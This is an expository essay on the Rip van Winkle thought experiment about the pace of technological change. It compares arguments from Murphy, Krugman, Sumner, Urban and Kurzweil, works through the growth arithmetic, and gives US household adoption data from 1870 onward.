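# The Rip van Winkle Thought Experiment and the Pace of Technological Change

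## The thought experiment and its main versions

The Rip van Winkle comparison is a thought experiment about the pace of technological change. In it, a person falls asleep and wakes several decades later. The stranger the world seems to the sleeper, the more it must have changed. Comparing a sleeper from an earlier period with one from a later period gives a rough test of whether change is speeding up. Economists, physicists, bloggers and AI forecasters have all used the thought experiment, and they disagree on the result.

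The name comes from Washington Irving's short story *Rip Van Winkle* (1819), about a villager in the Catskill Mountains of New York. Rip drinks from a stranger's keg, falls asleep on the mountain and wakes twenty years later, having slept through the American Revolution. The village has grown and people dress differently. The portrait of King George on the inn sign now has a blue coat instead of a red one and is labelled "General Washington". When Rip tells a crowd at an election that he is a loyal subject of the king, they take him for a spy.

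Irving describes no new machine, tool or vehicle among the things that bewilder Rip, who soon goes back to his bench at the inn door, since "the changes of states and empires made but little impression on him". The changes in older tales of long sleep are not technological either. The Seven Sleepers of Ephesus wake after some two centuries to find that the Roman Empire has turned Christian, and the Greek sage Epimenides comes home after fifty-seven years to find strangers on the family farm. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, uses the unchanged village in *The Rip Van Winkle Illusion*. Watters writes that the sign on the inn now reads "AI" and that salespeople want everyone to marvel at it, though it read "AI" years ago too.

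Rip van Winkle wakes after twenty years to find that there has been a revolution, but he encounters no new technology. Later in the nineteenth century, the sleeper became a way to measure technological change. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward: 2000-1887*, a man from the 1880s arrives in the year 2000, and his hostess astonishes him by playing a live orchestra through a kind of speakerphone. Bellamy could expect readers to judge how much a century had changed by its devices. The economist Paul Krugman, who retells the scene in *Technology and the triumph of pessimism*, counts Bellamy among the first prominent figures to see that rapid technological progress had become a lasting feature of modern life.

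### Pace, acceleration, invention, diffusion

Much of the later argument depends on a few terms that people often confuse. The *pace of change* is the amount of change per unit of time, on a stated measure. Krugman notes that about one in five American households had a washing machine around 1920, and that by 1970 almost everyone had one or had access to one. On that measure the pace was roughly 1.6 percentage points a year. *Acceleration* is an increase in the pace itself. A household that acquired two new kinds of machine every decade for a century would see a great deal of change but no acceleration. If it acquired two in the first decade, four in the second and eight in the third, the change would also be accelerating.

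*Invention* is the first working example of a thing, and *diffusion* is its spread from first use to common use. The gap between invention and common use can be very long. The British economist John Kay pointed out in 2016 that Richard Trevithick drove a steam car, the Puffing Devil, on the roads of Cornwall in 1801, yet most households could not have a car until late in the period from 1870 to 1970. By contrast, the smartphone went on sale in 2007, by Kay's dating, and 1.5 billion were in use nine years later.

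*Everyday technology* means the devices and services that ordinary households use, such as the refrigerator. It excludes scientific instruments such as the cryogenic image slicer, which the physicist Tom Murphy mentions in *You Call this Progress?* (2015) as one of his own inventions.

### Two sleepers, 65 years each

That essay, on Murphy's blog Do the Math, also contains the cleanest form of the thought experiment. One sleeper goes from 1885 to 1950 and another from 1950 to 2015. Both are away for 65 years, about a lifetime, and each knows only the world they left. The reader has to judge which sleeper would find the new surroundings harder to understand, considering who would see more "magic" and who would have more familiar points of reference.

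Murphy thinks the answer is obvious. The sleeper from 1885 has never seen a car, an aeroplane, a radio, a television or an electric toaster, and knows nothing of radar or the atomic bomb. The sleeper from 1950 takes a mobile phone for a cordless telephone and a computer for an interactive television. Satellite navigation might look like magic, but Murphy jokes that it looks that way to people today too. He concludes that the pace of major breakthroughs has slowed but not stopped.

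The comparison depends a good deal on how loosely the sleepers may match new inventions to ones they already know. If a computer counts as a sort of television, then a car could count as a small locomotive that needs no rails, and a radio as a telegraph that talks. Someone from 1885 knew both locomotives and telegraphs well. I suspect most readers would still think the earlier sleeper, who has to make sense of aeroplanes and moving pictures at home, has the harder time, but by less than Murphy's lists suggest.

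 Those lists also reflect a choice of words, since "computer" takes up one entry and kitchen appliances take up three.

Murphy's supporting argument measures change differently, by when things were invented. He was born in 1970 and claims, admitting that he overstates, that no major new invention arrived in the next 45 years. Computers, lasers and mobile phones already existed in 1970, and satellite navigation refined an older radio system. But a sleeper would notice which technologies had come into common use, and hardly any household in 1970 had a computer or a mobile phone. Everyday technology can keep changing for decades without major new inventions, and Murphy himself grants that the internet has been transformative.

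His case is stronger for spaceflight, where progress can be measured by how far people have travelled from the ground. Before powered flight, people could rise some tens of metres and probably survive. The first Moon landing, 65.6 years after the first aeroplane flight, extended that range by seven orders of magnitude, or about a factor of ten per decade. At the same pace, people would have been twice as far out as Pluto by 2015, but they had gone no farther than the Moon. The pace collapsed, but this is only one measure of technological change, and it affects few households.

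### One long life against another

In the lifetime version, the writer replaces the sleeper with a person who lived through the earlier period, often a grandparent, and compares the changes in that life with those in a more recent one. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, chose someone who lived from 1860 to 1960. This person saw electricity enter the home and cars and aeroplanes replace horses, and perhaps survived to 1960 only because contaminated water and smallpox no longer killed so many people. They could never have expected to see or hear Abraham Lincoln, but they could watch and hear John Kennedy in their living room. Kay thought internet shopping was a minor novelty compared with these changes.

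Kay had a second reason for doubting that change was speeding up. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, had projected past trends in innovation to the end of the century. They did well on electronics, foreseeing fax machines, real-time banking and perhaps even pocket phones. Kay found that very little of what they expected outside electronics had happened. There were no personal flying platforms, no human hibernation and no programmed dreams. Kay suggested that one extraordinary sector had misled people about all the others. But the forecasters may have misread the earlier trend, in which case their failed predictions are weaker evidence about the later one.

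In a May 2015 Econlib post, the economist Scott Sumner used his grandmother's life to argue that change is slowing down "really fast". His is probably the best-known grandmother example in this literature. She was born in 1890 in small-town Wisconsin, in a home that probably had no indoor plumbing, electric light or telephone. She lived to see jet travel, computers, atomic bombs and antibiotics, and died in the week of the Moon landing. Sumner was born into a world that already had all of those, and at nearly 60 he was living in the same world "plus the internet and cell phones".

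Sumner's grandmother lived about 79 years, while Sumner had lived only 60. Her first 60 years end around 1950, before passenger jets and well before the Moon landing. They still include the car, the radio, the atomic bomb and antibiotics, so she still saw more change than Sumner, but by a smaller margin. In 2014 Phil, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, avoided this problem by comparing the first 49 years of a grandfather's life with Phil's own life so far. The grandfather, who grew up with a hand pump, an outhouse and a horse-drawn carriage, still saw more change.

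The lifetime version compares whole human lives, usually within one family and one country. The reader judges how much changed between the beginning and end of each life. This means comparing two lists rather than imagining the shock of waking, and the comparison depends on how whoever writes the lists groups the items. Matt Moore, one of Sumner's readers, objected that the internet is not a small change just because one word covers it. Moore would have given up everything else on the list first, except antibiotics. Grouping can also have the opposite effect on the comparison, because electric light, the refrigerator and the washing machine become one entry if they are listed as "electricity".

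Phil acknowledged the difficulty of answering someone who insists that wireless internet matters as much to daily life as the telephone did. "What can I say?" he wrote. He also separated two claims that people tend to blur when they tell grandparent stories, and argued that life had become no different since the 1960s, rather than no better. He got the idea from a 1969 Elmore Leonard novel, which seemed to date from the 1990s or later until he came to a character's "hundred thousand dollar house."

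### Krugman's kitchen

Krugman's version sends the traveller backwards. Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross and Paul Krugman talk science fiction and economics* (2009) reproduces a conversation from the World Science Fiction Convention in Montreal in August 2009, in which Krugman called the kitchen a favourite test. Each visitor in his example goes back roughly half a century. A modern person who walked into a 1950s kitchen would find it "a little pokey" but would know what to do. Someone from the 1950s would be unhappy in a kitchen of 1909 but might just manage, while someone from 1909 would be hopeless in one from 1859. In a separate talk at the convention, according to io9's *Krugman Explains Why Progress Is Slowing Down*, Krugman said more generally that the pace of change had been falling generation by generation.

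A later version of the test used a whole home instead of a room. In *'Futurism' is in the past* (2016), a review of the economist Robert Gordon's history of American living standards, Krugman wrote that a modern visitor would find a 1940s city apartment "basically functional". It had plumbing, a gas range, electric light, a refrigerator and a telephone. The visitor would miss television and the internet but would not be horrified or disgusted. City people of 1940 were horrified and disgusted when they walked into 1870-style housing, which still stood in the rural South.

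In this version, the room stays fixed and the reader judges whether a visitor could cope, and with how much discomfort. This lets readers consult their own reactions instead of guessing at those of a farmer from 1885. Old kitchens also survive, so anyone can try the experiment. The economist Tyler Cowen has done roughly this. In Marginal Revolution's *The Kitchen Test* (2011), he reports cooking in a 1950s kitchen, using the microwave only reluctantly, and seeing no disadvantage in the food.

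*The Office Test* (2011), a reply to Cowen, applied the experiment to an office instead of a kitchen. An office probably had slide rules, a typewriter, a desk and a phone in 1918 and much the same in 1957, but by 2011 it had computers. Changing the room therefore reverses the answer, even with the same dates. A kitchen may be a fair sample of housework but a poor one of clerical work, and the thought experiment provides no way to decide how much weight each deserves.

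The thought experiment can also miss changes in things that still look familiar. *Better eats*, an essay in the magazine *Works in Progress*, accepts that the kitchen of 2020 looks mostly like that of 1960 but argues that what people cook in it has changed dramatically. *Cowen on Innovation* (2011) makes a similar point about cars. Its author's father bought a new Oldsmobile in 1959. The dealer had to install the radio and the seatbelts, the car soon leaked oil, and it did not always start in the cold. A time traveller would still recognise a later car as a car, and so would hardly notice forty or fifty years of improvement.

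The economist David Henderson, also writing at Econlib, listed what would be missing from the family home of 1967. The television was black and white and got four channels. The washing machine had a wringer, there was no dryer or dishwasher, and the shower was a hose that fitted over the bath tap. Henderson reckoned that a third of the household's present wealth would still buy virtually all the modern replacements. Since dishwashers and dryers already existed in 1967, he is describing diffusion, which Krugman's well-equipped city apartment leaves out. A visitor to an ordinary house of the period might have more to complain about.

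Going backwards in time is also easier than going forwards, because a modern visitor to 1940 would already know something about the period from films and relatives, while a visitor from 1940 would have no such knowledge of 2016. If a modern person feels at ease in a 1940s kitchen, that is therefore only weak evidence that its original owner would feel at ease in a modern one.

### Has change sped up or slowed down?

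Murphy, Kay, Sumner, Phil and Krugman all conclude that change has slowed since 1970, though most of them make an exception for computing. They date the fast period differently. In Montreal, Krugman put it between 1840 and the 1920s, but when following Gordon he put it between 1870 and 1940. Phil chose 1900 to 1950. Sumner, in The Money Illusion's *The modern world*, saw a single explosion of change from 1900 to the 1960s.

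The opposing view is that change is speeding up, so that each generation of sleepers would need a shorter sleep to get the same shock, as in the blogger Tim Urban's version. Some of the evidence offered for this view shows only that change is fast. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) stresses how dramatically the world can change within one lifetime, which would also be true if the pace were steady. The economics writer Noah Smith comes closer to answering the kitchen argument. In Noahpinion's *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* (2023), he argues that the internet, social media and smartphones have made the world of his childhood almost unrecognisable, above all in how people socialise, which a visitor would not see by inspecting the stove and the plumbing.

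Some of the writers have also changed their views over time. By 2021, Cowen was arguing in *The end of our 50-year stagnation* that breakthroughs in science and medicine were ending the slow period. In *Technology and Social Change* (2026), Krugman acknowledges that AI may be the most rapidly adopted major new technology in history, but he finds its economic impact still unclear. Rapid adoption of AI does not settle whether technological change was slow in the fifty years before it.

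The dispute matters to AI forecasters because it affects where they start. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If the pace of change has been rising for two centuries, the arrival of transformative AI within a few decades would look like a continuation of the trend. If the pace instead peaked before 1970, the same forecast implies a sharp reversal, and the case for it has to come from AI itself. In his review of Gordon, Krugman found the argument for a lasting slowdown powerful, but named artificial intelligence as one way it could turn out wrong. Ten years later, in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), Krugman looked to history for guidance about AI, and conceded that this is an odd thing to do with a technology that by definition has no precedent.

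## What "faster change" can mean

A sleeper's surprise is a feeling, while acceleration is a fact about how a pace changes over time. Getting from one to the other takes several steps, and the writers who use the thought experiment seldom spell them out. Suppose everyone agreed that a sleeper who goes from 1950 to 2015 would be more surprised than one who goes from 1885 to 1950. To conclude that technological change sped up, they would also have to accept that:

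- a sleeper's surprise tracks the amount of change during the sleep;
- people today can imagine that surprise correctly;
- the two intervals are comparable;
- more surprise in the later interval means a faster pace.

Murphy, who thinks the sleeper from 1885 would be more bewildered, needs the same premises to conclude that change has slowed down.

### From surprise to pace

Surprise depends on what the sleeper expected and on what changed. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, points out that people once expected the future to be much like their present, whereas everyone now expects continuous technological progress. A farmer who assumed that his grandchildren would plough as he did would be astonished by a tractor. Someone who fell asleep in 1950 after reading about rockets might be disappointed to find no Moon bases in 2015. If the same amount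 of change surprises later sleepers less, the comparison is biased towards finding a slowdown.

Surprise may also have a ceiling. Suppose that fifty unfamiliar devices are enough to bewilder anyone completely. A sleeper who meets sixty and a sleeper who meets six hundred would then react in the same way, even though the second has missed ten times as much. A ceiling can make a larger change seem equal to a smaller one, but it can't make it seem smaller, so it doesn't answer Murphy's argument. If the sleeper from 1950 would understand most of 2015, as Murphy believes, that sleeper is well below the ceiling and has been less surprised. The ceiling matters more for sleeps of several centuries, after which almost anyone might be lost.

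The sleeper's surprise is hard to imagine accurately because the reader already lives in one of the periods being compared. People who use a smartphone every day are used to it, and they may underestimate how much it would surprise a sleeper from 1950. However, the reader only has to judge which of two people would be more surprised, which is easy when the gap is wide but close to guesswork when it is narrow.

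Comparing two intervals of the same length can still mislead, because inventions arrive in clumps and the choice of dates determines which interval they fall in. Murphy notes on Do the Math that the telephone, which he dates to 1875, just missed the list of things that would be new to his first sleeper. If both his sleeps began ten years earlier, the dividing line would fall in 1940 instead of 1950. The atomic bomb and the microwave oven would move from the earlier sleeper's list to the later one's, and the iPhone, which went on sale in 2007, would drop out. I doubt that this would change Murphy's verdict, but it could easily change the result of a closer comparison.

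Finally, two sleeps give only two average paces. If the second average is higher, the pace may have been rising all along, or it may have jumped once and then stayed level. Only a steady rise would be a reason to expect an even faster pace in the next interval.

### Gains and ratios

"More change" can mean more *absolute change*, the difference between two levels, or more *proportional change*, the ratio between them. The same record can show acceleration by one measure but not the other.

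An imaginary index of technology that starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year reaches about 362 after 65 years and about 1,312 after 130. The index grows by a factor of 3.62 during each sleep, so the pace is steady in proportional terms. In absolute terms, the first sleeper misses a gain of 262 points and the second a gain of 950.

Suppose growth halves to 1% a year when the second sleep begins. The index still gains about 329 points during that sleep, more than during the first, so absolute change rises even though the growth rate has halved. The second sleeper would miss fewer points than the first only if growth fell below about 0.84% a year.

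| Growth of the index | Level after 65 and 130 years | Gain in each interval | Ratio in each interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year throughout | 362 and 1,312 | 262, then 950 | 3.62, then 3.62 |
| 2% a year, then 1% | 362 and 692 | 262, then 329 | 3.62, then 1.91 |
| 2 points a year throughout | 230 and 360 | 130, then 130 | 2.30, then 1.57 |

A person who stayed awake through the period in the second row would see a sharp slowdown, even though the second sleeper would miss more than the first. The index gains about seven points in the last year of 2% growth and fewer than four the year after, and it never again gains seven in a single year during the 130 years.

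The third row, where the index gains the same number of points every year, may be closest to the economic record. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain, grows exponentially. Many take it as a measure of technology. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that it has instead grown linearly across countries and periods. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the two models on American data and found that the data favoured the additive model, even when they started from a low prior probability for it. On this evidence, productivity has risen by similar amounts over time, so its percentage growth rate has fallen. According to NYU Stern's summary of Philippon's work, economists have taken the falling growth rate as a sign that people have become less innovative.

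Philippon also finds that the size of the steps changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Two sleepers, one before and one after any of those dates, would miss different amounts of change even if the pace had been constant during each sleep. Productivity is very different from everyday technology, but the result is a reason not to infer a trend from two intervals.

#### The case for proportions

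Luis Santos argues in *Experiencing Change* (UXPA Magazine, 2009) that people should judge a change by its size relative to what came before. He thinks they should not credit a new technology with what earlier technologies had already achieved, just as a company doesn't measure a year's growth by its total revenue. In the 1840s the electric telegraph cut the time to send a one-page message from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes, a factor of about 3,000, and cut the cost by a factor of 100. Santos concludes that information technology has changed daily experience far less than the inventions of the previous two centuries did.

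Proportions also give the same answer whether one counts minutes per message or messages per minute, while absolute differences can give opposite answers. Suppose, in this example, that an email takes five seconds. The telegraph saved more time per message than email did, almost ten days compared with less than five minutes. But email added more messages per hour, raising the rate from 12 an hour to 720, while the telegraph had raised it from one every ten days to 12 an hour. The ratios are 2,880 for the telegraph and 60 for email by either measure.

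But proportional measures don't always show faster change in the past. Kurzweil estimated that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, and every year by 2001. That is roughly a factor of ten per decade in the earlier period and a factor of a thousand in the later one. Santos's verdict therefore depends partly on choosing messages and railways over calculation. Proportions are also useless when the starting level is zero, as it was before anyone heard a voice on a radio at home. Some of Santos's best examples rest instead on judgements about what matters in a life. He argues, probably rightly, that central heating would affect a housewife on the Kansas plains in the 1890s, who had to gather buffalo chips for fuel, more than Facebook would affect a typist from the 1950s.

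People may also not notice proportions. Kurzweil recalls that the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years, and everyone noticed. The number of nodes quadrupled both times, but the first gain was 60,000 and the second was 60 million. If sleepers react to absolute gains, steady proportional growth will look to them like acceleration.

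### Urban's Die Progress Unit

Murphy fixes the number of years and compares the shock. Tim Urban instead fixes the level of shock and asks how many years it takes to produce it, in Wait But Why's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), a popular introduction to AI. His *Die Progress Unit* is the amount of progress that would make a traveller from the past die of shock.

Urban imagines a time machine bringing a man from 1750 to 2015. The man sees cars, talks to people who were across the ocean that morning, and hears music performed fifty years earlier. The shock might kill him. If he then brought a man from 1500 to 1750, that man would be impressed but would survive. For the shock to be fatal, he would have to fetch a hunter-gatherer from about 12,000 BC, before farming, who had never seen a city or an ocean-going ship. If the hunter-gatherer then brought someone forward from 24,000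 BC, that person would not be much impressed. To have the same effect, the hunter-gatherer would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people who had neither fire nor language.

So the unit took over 100,000 years at first, then about 12,000 years by Urban's count (his dates give nearly 14,000), and then a couple of hundred. In a talk that Knowledge at Wharton reported, Urban used George Washington as the man from 1750 and Leonardo da Vinci as the man who survived the trip from 1500.

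Because every traveller in Urban's design gets the same shock, nobody has to judge whether one shock is twice as large as another. A limit on how surprised people can be wouldn't matter either, as long as the chosen level of shock is below it. But Urban has to assume that the same amount of change would kill a hunter-gatherer and an eighteenth-century gentleman, and he admits that it's impossible to understand what the man from 1750 would go through. The intervals are guesses, and the man from 1750 might well have died of shock in 1900, so the last interval is only an upper limit.

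Even so, the intervals differ by more than any plausible error in the guesses could explain. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, an academic defence of acceleration, similarly suggests that centuries ago technology may have advanced too slowly for anyone to notice within one generation. Technology has plainly changed much faster since 1750 than it did in the Stone Age.

Krugman and Murphy could accept all of that. The slowdown they describe begins in the twentieth century, and the period from 1750 to 2015 fits inside Urban's last unit. The pace could have peaked in 1920 or in 2010 without changing the length of that unit. To test for a slowdown after 1970, Urban would need a much milder shock that takes perhaps twenty or thirty years to build up.

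Urban makes a claim about thirty-year intervals using the film *Back to the Future*, in which a teenager goes from 1985 to 1955. He thinks a teenager from 2015 would be much more out of place in 1985 than the film's teenager was in 1955, because the world of 1985 to 2015 was more advanced and therefore advanced faster. But he assumes acceleration to predict the teenager's reaction, so the predicted reaction can't count as evidence of acceleration.

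The literary scholar Alan Jacobs objected in *Kurzweilian Whiggery* that Urban was short of facts. Urban describes 1985 as a time before personal computers, but Jacobs was typing on a Macintosh that year. Jacobs also asked in which of the two thirty-year periods cars, television, household appliances, space exploration, weapons and cancer treatment changed more. For space exploration, at least, the answer is surely the earlier one. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more sympathetic to Urban. He wrote in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015) that the claim might hold for information technology but fail for most other areas, such as energy and transport.

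### Kurzweil's doubling

Urban attributes the pattern to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. According to this law, each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, so the rate of progress itself rises exponentially. Progress with any one method follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, climbing steeply and flattening out as the method reaches its limits. A new method then takes over. Kurzweil counts five such methods in computing, which are the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

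He uses the law to derive his famous estimate that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He reasons that the rate of progress doubles every decade. By the same measure, he estimates that the twentieth century brought only about 25 years of progress. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) and again in The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he lowered the twentieth-century figure to about 20 years and kept the estimate for the twenty-first.

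The rate in 2000 is defined as one year of progress per calendar year. If it doubles smoothly every decade, the rate *t* years after 2000 is 2^(*t*/10). Adding up the rate over the century after 2000 gives (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress. The same sum over the century before 2000 gives (10 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^−10), or about 14 years.

Kurzweil's figures are higher than both of these, but crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end gives totals close to his. The past century is then 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or about 20 years. The next century is 20 + 40 + 80 and so on up to 10,240, or 20,460 years. This shortcut also reproduces his claim that a hundred years of progress at the 2001 rate would take 25 calendar years, where smooth doubling gives 30. Both methods give the next century 1,024 times as much progress as the last, so the difference between them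 hardly matters.

The doubling time matters far more, and Kurzweil puts it in as an assumption. He supports it with lists of milestones that come closer and closer together. With smooth growth, other doubling times give very different centuries:

| The rate of progress doubles every | Past century, in years at the 2000 rate | Next century, in years at the 2000 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14 | 14,800 |
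| 20 years | 28 | 890 |
| 50 years | 54 | 220 |
| never | 100 | 100 |

With a doubling time of 20 years instead of 10, this century would bring about 94% less progress than Kurzweil expects. An observer could not have told from everyday life in 2000 which doubling time was right.

Claims about the past are easier to check. If the rate doubled every decade, the 1990s produced as much progress as the previous ninety years, which included the aeroplane, antibiotics, the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. At that rate of doubling, Murphy's second sleeper would have missed about ninety times as much progress as his first. Even people who think the sleeper from 1950 has the harder time would hesitate to call it ninety times harder. The 25 calendar years that Kurzweil allowed for a century of progress ended in 2026, so readers who remember 2001 can judge whether the world has changed that much.

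Calculations like these make sense for quantities that can be counted in units, such as computer storage. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on goals for computer research, observes that if storage doubles every 18 months, people will build as much new storage in the next 18 months as in all of history. Progress in general has no such unit, but Kurzweil extends the pattern from computing, gene sequencing and communications to technology as a whole.

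His mathematical model is also about computing. In its simple form, computing power is proportional to the knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on predictions of long-term technological change, identifies a similar assumption behind such forecasts: that new innovations add to technology in proportion to what already exists. The result changes if discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates. If the difficulty rose in proportion to existing knowledge, it would cancel the benefit of better tools, and knowledge would grow by the same amount each year. Jones and colleagues find that productivity has grown this way.

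In the simple model, whether change is accelerating depends on whether it is measured in gains or ratios. Something that doubles every decade grows by a constant 7.2% a year, even though its yearly gains keep getting larger. Kurzweil argues that in computing the growth rate has been rising too, since the doubling time fell from three years to one. That would be acceleration by either measure, and his figures for computers support it. He makes the same claim about technology as a whole, but his estimate of 20,000 years of progress doesn't include a rising growth rate, because it assumes that the doubling time stays at ten years throughout the century.

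Someone who accepts the law could reply that it describes what technology can do and wasn't meant to predict how strange a kitchen looks to a visitor. A computer may become a thousand times faster while its owner still uses it to write letters. This would explain why the 1990s didn't feel like half a century's worth of progress, let alone half of all progress since 1900. But then we can't use Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress to predict how surprised a sleeper from 2000 would be in 2100, or use the sleeper's surprise to test his law.

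## Everyday technology since 1870

For most of history, someone who slept through a lifetime would have woken to familiar tools. Max Roser of Our World in Data writes that the technologies our ancestors got used to as children were still central to their lives in old age. On Roser's timeline, our ancestors made stone tools for 2.4 million years before they controlled fire, and several thousand years passed between the inventions of agriculture, writing and the wheel. In recent generations, for the first time, people have commonly grown old with technologies they could not have imagined when they were young.

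In the United States, technological change began outside the home. Robert Gordon's *The end of economic growth* (2016) describes the world of a child born in 1820 as almost medieval, with candles for light, folk remedies for illness and no way to travel faster than a horse or a sailing ship. By the Civil War of 1861-65, the country had railways, steamships and the telegraph, and newspapers printed the results of battles within hours. But the typical American home of 1900 used little more mechanical energy than the home of 1800 or even 1700, according to PBS's *Machines in the Home*. Iron stoves had replaced open fireplaces, kerosene and gas had replaced candles and whale oil, and many women had foot-powered sewing machines. Someone who slept from 1830 to 1900 might have been astonished by train travel but still able to cook supper without help.

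### Home, street and sickroom

In 1870, working-class Americans carried water indoors in pails, warmed it over the hearth and bathed in a large tub in the kitchen. This was such a nuisance, Gordon writes, that some people bathed once a month. Men bought their clothes in shops, but women made their own at home. Kerosene lamps were dim and dangerous. Lamp accidents killed thousands of people every year, according to a Knowledge at Wharton review of the book on which Gordon's article is based. Horses did most of the hauling in the streets, and feeding them took a quarter of the country's farmland.

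A doctor in 1870 could do little about an infection, because Louis Pasteur was only beginning to develop the theory that germs cause disease. Life expectancy was about 45 years. In 1880, 215 of every 1,000 babies died in infancy, and the rate had been about that high for hundreds of years.

By 1900 the light bulb, the telephone and the car all existed, but few households had them. That year 3% of households had electric light, and the country had 8,000 registered motor vehicles. Thomas Edison's first commercial power station opened in New York in 1882 and had 59 customers after a month. The White House got electricity in 1891, and according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, President Benjamin Harrison and his wife were so nervous that they asked the staff to work the switches. The Boston Fed, using estimates by the economist Stanley Lebergott, reports that 24% of households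 had running water in 1890 and 13% had a flush toilet. Muncie, Indiana, was better off than most places, but according to PBS it had fewer than two dozen complete bathrooms that year.

The city home changed almost completely between 1900 and 1940. By 1940 nearly all urban homes had electricity, 94% had water and sewer pipes, more than 80% had an indoor flush toilet and 56% had a refrigerator. Gordon calls such a home "networked" because it had electricity, gas, water, sewerage and a telephone, while the house of 1870 had none of these. The street changed even faster, and by 1930 Americans owned 26.8 million motor vehicles, or 89 for every 100 households.

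Infant deaths fell from 215 per 1,000 births in 1880 to 27 in 1950. Knowledge at Wharton attributes the longer lives of this period mainly to running water, indoor plumbing and electricity, more than to medicine. Somebody who fell asleep in 1870 and woke up in 1940 would have found that far fewer children caught deadly infections, but that doctors still had few ways to cure them. Penicillin was still confined to the laboratory in 1940, and antibiotics came into use over the next decade or so. Gordon also dates procedures for coronary artery disease, and radiation and chemotherapy for cancer, to between 1940 and 1970.

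By 1970 nearly every home had electric light, running water and a refrigerator. Television, which 12% of households had in 1950, had become common. Passenger jets had been flying close to the speed of sound since 1958, and life expectancy had reached about 72.

A sleeper who dozed off in 1970 and woke in 2000 would have recognised most of the house. Gordon thinks the microwave oven is the only new kitchen appliance since 1970 to have made much difference. The unfamiliar objects would have been the mobile phone and the home computer, which spread in the 1980s and gained web access in the 1990s. Smartphones came later, and close to 85% of urban and suburban users had one by the end of 2019, according to Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019).

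| Percentage of US households with | 1890-1900 | 1920 | 1940 | 1950 | 1970 | 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running water | 24 | – | 74 | – | nearly 100 | 99 or more |
| Flush toilet | 13 | – | 60 | 71 | 93 or more | 99 or more |
| Complete plumbing | – | – | 55 | 65 | 93 | 99 |
| Electric light | 3 | 35 | 79 | 94 | nearly 100 | nearly 100 |
| Mechanical refrigerator | 0 | 1 | 44 | 80 | nearly 100 | nearly 100 |
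| Washing machine | – | 8 | – | – | most | most |
| Car | almost 0 | – | – | 79 (1960) | 83 | 90 |
| Telephone | – | – | – | 79 (1960) | 87 | 98 |
| Radio | 0 | almost 0 | 83 | 96 | most | most |
| Television | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | 12 | most | most |
| Computer and internet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | most |
| Smartphone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 85 (2019) |

The later figures for plumbing, cars and telephones come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Units—Historical Trends for Selected Characteristics*. Complete plumbing means hot and cold piped water, a bathtub or shower, and a flush toilet, so at least as many homes had running water and flush toilets as had complete plumbing.

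The early figures are less certain, because the census had no question about home lighting until 1940. The 1920 figures come from Econlife's *Technology and the Gender Gap* (2014), a blog post that draws on Lebergott. Krugman's estimate for washing machines around 1920 was about one household in five, more than twice the Econlife figure. The smartphone figure counts people instead of households. Our World in Data's *Technology Diffusion* also counts people for smartphones, but most of its other series count households. If three of the four adults in a household own a smartphone, the share is 75% of adults but 100% of households.

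The table also leaves out the icebox, a cabinet cooled by a block of ice, which 48% of households had in 1920. A sleeper from one of those homes would have understood a refrigerator at once and been glad to no longer need ice deliveries. The refrigerator and running water each take up one row in the table, but moving from a well in the yard to a tap over the sink was probably a bigger change than replacing an icebox with a refrigerator.

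### Gordon's special century

Gordon calls the years from 1870 to 1970 the "special century". He argues that a cluster of "Great Inventions" in the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, transformed nearly every part of American life at once, including food, clothing, housing, transport, health and work. The changes came unusually fast, and many could happen only once.

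The claim that these changes could happen only once rests partly on arithmetic. The share of homes with electricity cannot rise above 100%. Infant mortality fell by 188 deaths per 1,000 births between 1880 and 1950, which left only 27, so a fall of that size could not happen again. The urban share of the population rose from 24.9% in 1870 to 73.7% in 1970 and cannot triple again. The share of homes with complete plumbing rose by 38 percentage points between 1940 and 1970, but by only about 6 points in the next thirty years, because fewer than 7% of homes still lacked it in 1970.

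So the pace of change in any one of these technologies had to fall, however inventive people were. The railway and the telegraph could also spread across the country only once, and they did so before the special century or early in it, but other technologies followed. The slowdown Gordon describes therefore also depends on the claim that the technologies that spread after 1970 mattered less than those that had already spread. He says directly that some inventions are more important than others, and elsewhere he argues for this by asking people to choose between indoor plumbing and recent gadgets.

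His best evidence is how broad the earlier change was. Between 1870 and 1940, housewives stopped carrying water, wood and coal, stopped making most of their own clothes, and could expect far more of their children to survive. Their husbands were less likely to work on farms and worked shorter hours, and their teenage sons were more likely to be in school. After 1970, computers changed office work, entertainment and communication, but people still drove cars and cooked on stoves much as before. Someone who fell asleep in a city in 1870 and woke in 1940 would have found almost every routine part of the day different.

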